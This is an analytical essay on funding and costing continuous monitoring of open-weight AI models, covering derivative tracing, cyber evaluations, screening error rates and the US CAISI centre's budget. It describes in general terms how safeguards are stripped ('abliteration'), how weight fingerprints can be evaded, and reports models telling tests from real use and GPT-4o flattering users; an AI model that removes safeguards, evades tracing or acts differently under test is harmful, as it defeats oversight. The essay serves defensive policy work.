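# Who could be paid to monitor open AI models continuously

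## What monitoring open models involves and how to judge who does it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to users. People often call such models "open source", but most developers don't release their training data or training code, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer the narrower term "open-weight". Developers and users publish and download the models on websites called model hubs. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026).

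A company that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use the model, cut off those who abuse it and fix a fault for everybody at once. Nobody has this control over a model with open weights. The nearest substitute is continuous monitoring, which means tracking a model and its altered versions after release, testing them repeatedly and warning people about any problems found. Nobody now pays an institution to do this for open models in general. The plausible candidates are government testing bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union; Hugging Face; the developers; insurers; and charitably funded observatories.

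### One model and its descendants

Suppose a company trains a language model called Sorrel and uploads the weights to a hub. Sorrel has safeguards, which here means it has been trained to refuse requests for things like working ransomware. On release day, an outside observer can see the model file, licence, documentation and download count, and can run and probe the model without asking anyone's permission. Neither the observer nor the company can see what happens to the downloaded copies.

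A firm that sells software to hospitals now fine-tunes Sorrel, training it further on a few thousand medical letters, and uploads the result. The new model is a derivative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by training, compressing or merging another model's weights; sharing a design is not enough. The firm can name Sorrel as the parent in a field on the model's page, for which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* distinguishes four relations: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. So the observer may have a declared parent, and certainly has two sets of weights to compare. The observer cannot tell from the page whether the safeguards survived, and the firm may not know either. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that standard evaluations often miss the damage.

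Somebody else removes Sorrel's safeguards on purpose. One common technique, "abliteration", finds the small part of the model's internal machinery that governs refusal and deletes it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags advertising this sort of treatment. Those models are easy to find because their uploaders want them found, but a stripped Sorrel under a bland name looks like any other fine-tune until someone tests it. People without the skill to strip a model can still get a stripped one because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one competent team can do the work and re-release a version that ordinary users download and run.

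Next a hobbyist compresses the stripped copy, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a laptop. Hugging Face encourages uploaders to put such "quantized" versions on their own page and link them to the parent. Even without the link, the compressed weights still closely resemble the parent's. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.998 between a heavily compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B and its original, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. But at that level of compression the rounding errors are about as large as the changes a light fine-tune makes. A monitor could tell from the weights that the hobbyist's file descends from Sorrel, but might well have to run it to find out whether it came from the original or the stripped copy.

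Finally, a start-up trains a Sorrel derivative further and sells it as a coding assistant under its own name, keeping the new weights on its own servers. An observer can examine only the website and the product's answers. Something similar happened in March 2026, when the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed that it had built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, only after users spotted references to Kimi. Cursor's own *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) clearly states that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, but outsiders found out from a few stray references that a more careful seller would have removed.

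The largest blind spot lies outside this chain. Anyone can download Sorrel, disconnect the computer from the internet and use the model for whatever they like. They can also do the stripping offline, so that no altered copy ever appears in public. Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect signals, including abuse that companies detect on comparable proprietary systems, publicly hosted derivatives and shared incident reports, but concede that these reveal classes of misuse without closing the gap. A monitor of open models therefore watches what people publish rather than what they do. It will tend to miss a capable criminal group that makes its own modifications, but it has a much better chance of catching the moment when a dangerous version becomes available to everyone else.

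### Why a test at launch is not enough

Testing models only before release, as developers already do, would cost far less than continuous monitoring. One problem is that these tests measure a version that a hostile user will not be running. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the effects of adversarial fine-tuning. Even against a model that resists thousands of steps of such training, they note, an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

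Developers should attack their own models before release and judge the worst version they can produce. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 overview of methods from the British government's testing body, names audits with full access to the weights as one of the two most important techniques. The other is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to recover. But a worst-case test covers only the attacks that the testers thought of and had the resources to run. Attackers can vary the data, the training method and every setting, and can prune or merge the model instead of fine-tuning it. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, and defences that hold against some of these attacks have failed against others.

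Test methods also improve while the model file stays the same. A little extra training, or a technique that lets the model reason for longer, can lift its performance well above what the developer advertised, so a model that looked harmless in March may look different in November to someone with better tools. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes any one-off result less trustworthy.

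Nobody can take back an open model's weights once they are released. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month and which OpenAI cannot roll back in the same way.

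Monitoring is still useful after a model's release because people can respond to a problem, but only if someone notices it. A hub can stop offering the file, which the UK AI Security Institute judges still slows its spread. Companies that have built on the model can switch to another, and defenders can prepare for what it makes possible. The developer can hold back the next version or offer a safer replacement.

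### NTIA's proposal and the four tasks

The idea of a paid federal monitor goes back to 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, was considering policy on "dual-use foundation models". These are, roughly, large general-purpose models that could do serious harm as well as good. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compared three options: restricting the release of weights, evaluating the models continuously while building up the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose continuous evaluation because it thought the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

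NTIA's *Recommendations* describe a cycle in which the government collects evidence, evaluates it and acts on the result. For each risk, officials would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each, and a list of possible responses if a threshold were crossed. Closed models would serve as an early warning, since open models tend to catch up with them. NTIA called the time this takes the "policymaking runway". Its length matters because a restriction works best before a capability has appeared in weights that anyone can copy.

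The agency acknowledged that monitoring would cost the government a lot and burden small companies, that compelled disclosure could expose trade secrets, and that a badly run programme might waste public money without reducing much risk. It also admitted that the government did not then have the capacity to do the monitoring, and no federal programme on that scale has followed.

NTIA had in mind a government that would both discover problems and deal with them. Most of the other candidates cannot do both, so it helps to divide the work into four tasks. Tracing means finding out which model a derivative came from and where copies have spread. Testing ranges from a screening test, a cheap automatic check that picks out suspicious models, to a full evaluation, in which experts establish what a model can do and how its safeguards hold up when it is modified. Warning means telling the people who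 can use the information. It takes some judgement, because a public notice that a particular file gives excellent advice on making weapons can also lead people who want that advice to the file. Acting means changing the situation, as when a hub removes a model, a developer issues a safer one, or a regulator gives an order.

An institution may be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. For example, a university group could trace and test models but have no power to remove them, while a hub can remove a file in seconds but may have little desire to look for files to remove.

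### How tracing works

The other tasks depend on tracing. A warning about Sorrel is much more useful if someone can identify the four hundred other models that inherit the fault.

The simplest evidence is the parent model declared on a model's page. It is easy to look up, but the field is optional and nobody checks it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier research that found more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face document no parent.

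Comparing weights can show whether one model derives from another without relying on anyone's honesty. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights, whereas fine-tuning changes existing weights only slightly. If each model's weights are treated as a long list of numbers, the cosine of the angle between two lists is close to 1 for a fine-tuned model and its parent, and close to 0 for unrelated models. The modelDNA tool makes this comparison and three others on a sample of the weights. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, always from the same positions, and checks them against a library of 37 base models in about two minutes. It picked the right parent for all thirteen models tested whose parents were well documented, and none of 107 deliberately difficult wrong pairings crossed its threshold for reporting a match. Bin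 Adil and Aamir interpret this as "no errors at this scale", which seems right for so small a trial.

The same samples can even expose a merge, a model that someone has made by blending several others. If *y* is the sample from the merged model and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the samples from its parents, then approximately

*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …, with the α's adding up to 1,

and ordinary least squares recovers the proportions. For one blend of three models, whose maker had published the recipe, the estimates came within 0.011 of the true figures. The method does need a list of possible parents to start from.

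Disguised copies are harder to detect. An uploader can rearrange a model's weights so that it behaves exactly as before but no longer matches the original in a direct comparison. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a measure that such rearrangements left unchanged in its experiments, and that correctly sorted ten public models into three relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated models. Other published attacks have defeated fingerprints that people believed were robust, so this measure is unlikely to settle the problem. Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old one's outputs, because the new model inherits the old one's behaviour but none of its weights.

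A watermark is a signature that the developer adds before release. Some watermarks work through the software that generates the text, and anyone running that software can switch them off. Others are built into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that compression, fine-tuning, merging and pruning, all of which people do to open models, can each make current watermarks undetectable. Watermarks also help only if developers use them, and none of the technical reports that Casper and colleagues examined mentioned watermarks or any other means of tracing.

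The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though a determined person can get round it with some effort. It thinks the main barrier is likely to be building the methods into the platforms that distribute models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tools for tracing harmful models as a research priority, and disguised and distilled models clearly need more research. For most uploads, whose makers are hiding nothing, the methods look good enough to use now.

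In a July 2025 dispute, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the weights. Huawei denied it, the analysis disappeared from the web, and the argument continued in the international press. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis. They regard a false accusation as the worst mistake a tracing tool can make, and their tool gives no firm verdict when the evidence is middling. A paid monitor would need the same caution, as well as the standing that an anonymous group lacks.

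### Who would pay, and how to judge them

Monitoring has the features of a public good: people benefit whether or not they have paid, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. A warning about a stripped version of Sorrel helps every company that has built on Sorrel, the people criminals might have attacked with it, and Sorrel's competitors. Whoever paid for the warning would bear the full cost but get only a small share of the benefit, so each party does best by waiting for another to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument about AI safety research, where large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others lead to too little research. Monitoring has a similar cost structure, since somebody must build the reference library and the tests before the first warning goes out. A monitor could sell its findings privately to banks or insurers,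 but then the warning would not reach everybody else. A developer that gives its weights away also can't rely on user fees to fund monitoring, because most users pay it nothing.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reaches the usual conclusion that governments should fund AI evaluation as they fund other scientific measurement. It adds that the law should insulate evaluators from the companies they evaluate. But public money is one of several options, and governments can be bad funders too. Four tests apply to every candidate.

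The first thing to judge is an institution's incentive, meaning what it gains or loses by finding and reporting a problem, because this determines whether anybody looks. A developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in releasing it, as *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) stresses. Hiring an outsider does not always solve this. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators can face a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate are also their customers.

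An institution has the capacity to monitor open models if it has the staff, money, computing power and data to do the work year after year. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily participation can be mistaken for capacity. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks and translated test data for an international exercise in 2025, but the paper found no record that it ran any of the models itself.

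An institution is independent if it can choose what to test and publish the results against the wishes of its funders, government or industry. Independence is separate from capacity. Adan and colleagues observe that an evaluator may be free to publish but rely on precarious resources, or be well equipped but restricted in what it may report. Where the money originates matters more than the route it takes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that company money passed through an intermediary foundation still leaves the evaluator indirectly dependent on companies.

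It also matters whether the institution has the legal authority to demand information, order changes or have a model removed. Lacking that authority is less of an obstacle with open models than it would be elsewhere, because a monitor with no powers can still download the weights and test them. But it cannot make a developer hand over internal test results or a hub disclose who uploaded a file, and if it finds something dangerous, it can only ask for the file to be removed.

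## What a year of monitoring would cost

Hugging Face gains models much faster than anybody could test them. In the first seven months of 2026 the hub grew from 2.43 million public models to 2.96 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article about the company's summer report. That is roughly 2,500 more models a day, and the pace held until late November, when the hub had about 3.27 million. In September, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, the pages that each hold a model, a dataset or a small application, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

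So the cost of a year's monitoring depends mostly on how many of these models a monitor can safely ignore.

### How many models matter

Most models on the hub are barely used. By the summer, 85.6 per cent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent (about 44,000 models) accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. In March, Hugging Face (2026) had put the share with fewer than 200 at only about half, so the exact figure probably depends on how downloads are counted. But Hugging Face also found that downloads were concentrated, with the top 200 models accounting for 49.6 per cent.

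Download counts are a reasonable way to decide which models to look at first, but a low count is a poor reason to ignore a model, since a criminal needs only one copy. The counts also leave out private deployments, use through online services and copies distributed elsewhere, as TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out.

Nobody knows what share of the hub's models are derivatives. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and 82,506 of Google's models. The Qwen count was 2.6 times Meta's, so the three developers' models had about 290,000 derivatives in total, or a tenth of the hub at the time. That is a rough minimum, since it leaves out every other developer. If the finding that more than 60 per cent of models have no documented parent still holds, at most 1.3 million models have one, and an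 unknown number of the rest are also derivatives.

Even for a single model family, the number of derivatives varies by source. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" is included. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, claims more than 300,000.

The number of models without safeguards is just as uncertain. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 repositories by searching names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". The search terms also included "roleplay" and "unlock", so the count must have included some models that nobody had modified to remove safeguards. The search would also have missed modified models with bland names. The study tested 20 of the modified models, which complied with 80.0 per cent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models.

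In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed an "uncensored" version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B among the trending models, with 1.73 million downloads. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the top 5 per cent of uploaders accounted for over 60 per cent of downloads, so watching those accounts closely would cover much of the downloading.

There are far fewer original models. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists fifteen notable releases on Hugging Face in 29 days of June and July, a rate of about 190 a year. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of the open models its editors consider important, held 817 models from 270 organisations in September. The budget below assumes that a monitor would fully evaluate 1,000 derivatives a year and 50 new base models, which developers release as a starting point for others.

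### The price of running the tests

The best public figures for the cost of a serious evaluation come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026. It tested how well open models can hack, using two sets of tests. One set had 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, and companies that run models charge by the token.) The other test was a simulated company network, which each model attacked ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run. If a model uses its full allowance, the total is

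70 × 5 × 2.5 million + 10 × 100 million = 875 million + 1,000 million = 1.875 billion tokens.

AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the price per token is the same for the short tasks, the whole evaluation would cost about $860 for GLM-5.2 and $22 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

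| Models tested | At GLM-5.2's price | At DeepSeek V4-Pro's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model | $860 | $22 |
| 50 base models | $43,000 | $1,100 |
| 1,000 derivatives | $860,000 | $22,000 |
| The whole hub (3.27 million) | $2.8 billion | $73 million |

The last row only shows the scale of the problem. Many models on the hub classify images, transcribe speech or are too small to attempt a cyberattack, so nobody would want to run these tests on all of them.

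Assuming a single price is somewhat optimistic. GLM-5.2's list price is $4.40 per million output tokens, according to 凤凰网, nearly ten times the 46 cents per million that the simulated attack cost. The attack probably cost less per token because a model rereads its own notes at every step of a long attack, and companies charge much less for text a model reads than for text it writes. Short tasks involve less rereading, so they probably cost more per token.

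AISI's other cost figures support the same conclusion. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task on short tasks that both it and a closed rival solved every time. At 46 cents per million tokens, even five full-length attempts would cost $5.75. The whole evaluation costs about $890 if the $6.12 covers all five attempts, or about $2,600 if it covers a single attempt. The same calculation for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 28 cents per task, gives $32 or $110.

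AISI also has a larger set of 96 short tasks, which it has run with 50 million tokens per task. At GLM-5.2's price, those 4.8 billion tokens would cost about $2,200, not counting any simulated attacks. All these tests cover only hacking, and a monitor worried about biological weapons or fraud would need separate tests for each.

A few thousand dollars per model is little for an evaluation of this kind. Evaluating fifty base models would cost less than employing one person for a year.

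### What the token price leaves out

AISI could buy tokens from companies that already run GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but hardly any companies sell tokens for derivatives. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 then available on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. To test the hospital firm's version of Sorrel, or the stripped copy, a monitor would have to rent computers and run the model itself.

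The cost of that depends on the size of the model and on how efficiently the monitor runs it. If a large derivative needs eight specialised AI chips at $3 an hour each, and together they process 10,000 tokens a second, counting text that the model rereads, the 1.875 billion tokens take 52 hours and cost $1,250. The monitor pays this instead of the token price, so 1,000 such derivatives would cost $1.25 million. If a less practised team managed only 2,000 tokens a second, as it might well, the bill would be five times as large. Many derivatives are small enough for a single chip and would cost much less.

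A monitor also has to make some altered versions itself, so that it knows the worst case before someone else uploads it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 with 2024 technology. The largest open models now have over a trillion parameters, and a careful tester would try several methods. If the monitor makes five altered versions of each base model at $1,000 apiece, the resulting 250 versions would cost $250,000, not including the full evaluation each one needs.

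Tests also have to be replaced, because a task that most models can solve no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one, and tasks that leak onto the internet can end up in training data. Writing new tests takes skilled people a long time. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours just to complete its simulated attack, which has 32 steps across some 20 machines. Designing such a network and checking that it works surely takes far longer. We assume six people work on new tests all year.

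The remaining expense is staff to run the evaluations and interpret the results. They have to work out whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because the testing software crashed. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers had to notice the refusals and try again. This work is also hard to postpone, because interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. A result that arrives after three months is too late for most of the people who needed it.

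### A staged system

A monitor could keep costs down by running cheap checks on many models and expensive ones on few. A workable system might have four stages. The number of models reaching each stage is an assumption, but the hub's growth rate is not.

The first stage collects the metadata on each model's page: its name, size, type, declared parent, licence and downloads. This is cheap enough for a few academics. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected it for 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, and their dataset took up about 500 megabytes, or 10 gigabytes with the full text of the descriptions. Another academic team compiled a weekly download history for 851,000 models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Roughly 900,000 models appear in a year, and this estimate assumes that a monitor can exclude all but 100,000 of them as too small, built for the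 wrong kind of task, or duplicates.

Metadata gets worse the further a model is from the original. A third of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had no description, and descriptions tended to become shorter and more formulaic as people built on each other's models. A monitor should therefore pass a random sample of the discarded models to the next stage, to check whether it is discarding models it should keep.

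The second stage traces the remaining 100,000 models by their weights. At modelDNA's two minutes per model, one computer would take about 139 days. Tracing the whole hub would take about twelve and a half years of computer time, which a dozen or so machines could finish in a year. However, the reference library would need to grow well beyond modelDNA's 37 base models.

Tracing saves money later because many derivatives are near-copies. Laufer and colleagues describe the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants. Of its eighteen direct descendants, thirteen were compressed copies and five were fine-tunes. A monitor that has tested the original can usually skip a compressed copy unless there is reason for suspicion. We assume that grouping near-copies this way leaves 20,000 distinct models.

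The third stage is the screening test. The monitor runs each of the 20,000 models briefly, asking it a few hundred unsafe questions and giving it a few difficult tasks, at an assumed cost of $5 per model. The questions and the tasks are both necessary. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that small stripped models complied with unsafe requests about as readily as much larger ones, so a high compliance rate shows that the safeguards are gone but is little evidence of how useful the model's help is.

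The last stage is full evaluation. The 50 base models go straight to this stage, and 1,000 derivatives are also fully evaluated: the 250 the monitor modified itself, those the screening test picked out, and the most widely used of the rest.

### How screening errors set the number of staff

No screening test is perfect, and its mistakes largely determine how many people the monitor must employ. Let *N* be the number of models screened, *p* the share of them that are really dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and *f* the share of harmless models that it flags by mistake. Then

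number of alarms = *N* × [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

When dangerous models are rare, the second term is usually larger. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 20,000 models, or 200, are dangerous, and that the test flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The test then raises 180 correct alarms and 990 false ones. If an expert needs two days to check an alarm and works 220 days a year, the monitor needs between ten and eleven people just to check alarms, and they spend most of their time on harmless models. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.

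| Screening test | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of dangerous models, 5% of harmless ones | 180 | 20 | 990 | 10.6 |
| Flags 70% of dangerous models, 1% of harmless ones | 140 | 60 | 198 | 3.1 |
| Flags 90% of dangerous models, 1% of harmless ones | 180 | 20 | 198 | 3.4 |

The second row shows what happens if a monitor makes the same test stricter to save money. It needs seven fewer reviewers but misses three times as many dangerous models. The third row requires a better test. If we also assume that a reviewer costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the better test saves about $1.8 million a year compared with the first row, so it would make sense to spend a good deal of money on improving the screening test.

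Misses are harder to deal with because nobody sees them. The monitor could check a random sample of the models that passed. But if it checked 300 and found nothing wrong, it could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 per cent of the models that passed were dangerous. For the first row of the table, that could still be almost 190 models. At two days each, checking the sample would also take nearly three people a full year.

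AI agents could do much of the reading. If they cut the expert's time per alarm from two days to half a day, the first test in the table would need fewer than three reviewers. I don't expect agents to replace human reviewers entirely, because a person must be able to defend any public accusation against a developer.

### The whole bill

The budget below uses the first screening test and assumes that each employee costs $250,000 a year. It allows ten working days for evaluating a base model, two for a derivative and two for making a modified version. Only the $43,000 for testing base models comes from published prices. The other figures are assumptions or are calculated from them.

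| Work | Computing | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting metadata and tracing | $50,000 | 3 |
| Screening 20,000 models and checking alarms | $100,000 | 11 |
| Evaluating 50 base models | $43,000 | 2 |
| Making 250 modified versions | $250,000 | 2 |
| Evaluating 1,000 derivatives | $1,250,000 | 9 |
| Building new tests | none assumed | 6 |
| Warnings, security, legal advice and management | none assumed | 5 |
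| Total | $1.7 million | 38 |

Staff account for $9.5 million of the total of about $11.2 million a year, or 85 per cent. The price of tokens has little effect on the total, which would rise by less than $90,000 if evaluating a base model cost $2,600 instead of $860. The most important assumption is how efficiently the monitor can run derivatives. At 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be about $16 million, and computing would make up about 40 per cent.

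Technology companies often support research with free computing, but even if they donated all the computing in this budget, a monitor would still have to raise $9.5 million a year for salaries. That funding would have to be continuous, because experts who leave when a grant runs out take much of their knowledge with them.

Metadata and tracing alone would need three people and about $800,000 a year, which a university group or a charity could plausibly raise. The UK AI Security Institute, whose budget is tens of millions of pounds a year, could afford the full system, as could any large AI developer. A small charity would need a large and lasting grant to pay for it, and would do better to trace models and screen the most popular ones, leaving full evaluations to an organization with more staff.

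## The United States government's AI testing centre

The US government already employs people to download open-weight models, test them and publish what they find. They work in a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

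The centre is the obvious body to carry out the federal monitoring that NTIA proposed in 2024, and its test results are good enough to take seriously. But its published work covers only a few well-known models as their developers released them, and includes almost nothing on how other people then modify them.

### What the centre tests

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and the centre published its evaluation five weeks later. CAISI ran the model on eight benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers) covering hacking, programming, science and mathematics. It concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

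The scores are a little better than the summary's word "modest" suggests. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5 per cent and DeepSeek 36.7. On one mathematics contest, Kimi scored 93.1, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8. The two Chinese models tied at 40 per cent on Cybench, a second set of hacking tasks, so "modest" is defensible as an average. But the summary leaves out the 14-point gain on CVE-Bench, which tests a skill that matters to a monitor.

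The centre also measured censorship by asking politically sensitive questions in four languages and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers matched. Kimi matched about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The centre looked briefly at adoption too, and found that a month after release, Kimi had less than 5 per cent as many downloads as OpenAI's gpt-oss had at the same point.

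The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is more ambitious. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. To get that figure it borrowed from exam marking. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring students, gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. Here the models are the students. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the model's chance of solving the task is

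*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(δⱼ − θᵢ)),

which equals one half when ability and difficulty match. The centre then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

The centre reports ability in points, as chess federations do, and each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. To convert the gap into months, the centre identifies when the best American model was at DeepSeek's level. That model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

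| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Programming | 78% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
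| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |

### How far to trust the eight months

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then two months old. So the choice of tests accounts for most of the gap, and statistical noise for much less. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score is 28 points, which is two weeks of progress if the American frontier climbed from about 800 to 1,260 points in eight months.

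The centre had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, which answers the suspicion that it picked unflattering ones afterwards. It also ran the model on its own rented chips and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. But the overall result still depends heavily on which benchmarks are on the list. DeepSeek was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and 33 to 39 points behind on the other three. The centre gives each of the five subjects equal weight, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, so the three bad results make up half of the total weight.

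There may be a good reason for this. Most of the other six tests are nearly solved, so they can no longer distinguish a strong model from a very strong one. Two of the three bad results came from tests whose tasks are not public. A model that does well on public tests and badly on private ones may have seen the public tasks in training, or the private tests may measure something else. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they can't inspect PortBench, the centre's own test of translating programs from one programming language to another.

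The hacking score, which matters most for safety, is also the least reliable. The centre ran only a sample of the tasks and used its statistical model to estimate the rest. It capped each attempt at one million tokens (weighted by type), though a patient criminal would keep going. The UK institute allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attack. The centre acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of its token limits.

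Later estimates of the gap are mostly shorter. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released in June, to be similar overall to an American model from December and similar at hacking to one from February, which implies gaps of six and four months. UK AISI put the same model four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and for the shorter tasks it picked the same American equivalent as CAISI, Opus 4.6. In October, Barry estimated a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The estimates cover different models and skills, so they don't contradict one another. Together they suggest that NTIA's "policymaking runway" is now between four and eight months long.

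Interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, and the centre works fast enough to use some of that time. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 22 days after the model came out, and a public summary followed nine days later, which was late but still useful.

The centre hasn't published any systematic work on derivatives. If Sorrel were famous enough, the centre would test it, but not the hospital firm's version or the hobbyist's compressed copy. The GLM-5.2 assessment did examine the model's safeguards, which allowed it to help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. However, the model seemed harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open models. The centre acknowledges in the summary that these safeguards don't bind people who run the model on their own computers.

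### Money and staff

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This is about an eighth of what the British government spends on its equivalent. The year of monitoring described above would cost about $11.2 million, so the centre could not pay for it even if it did nothing else.

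The administration has asked to raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from the agency's budget office. The slides include no explanation for the extra million in the starting figure. At $28 million, full monitoring of open models would take 40 per cent of the centre's budget, which is a lot for one programme but possible. But the money would come out of a shrinking agency, since the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House's version of the budget would cut them slightly further.

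By mid-June the House had drafted its version and the Senate had not. The slides give no House figure for the centre. Five weeks after the new fiscal year began on 1 October, an Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still gave the allocation as $10 million. The centre therefore can't yet count on the increase.

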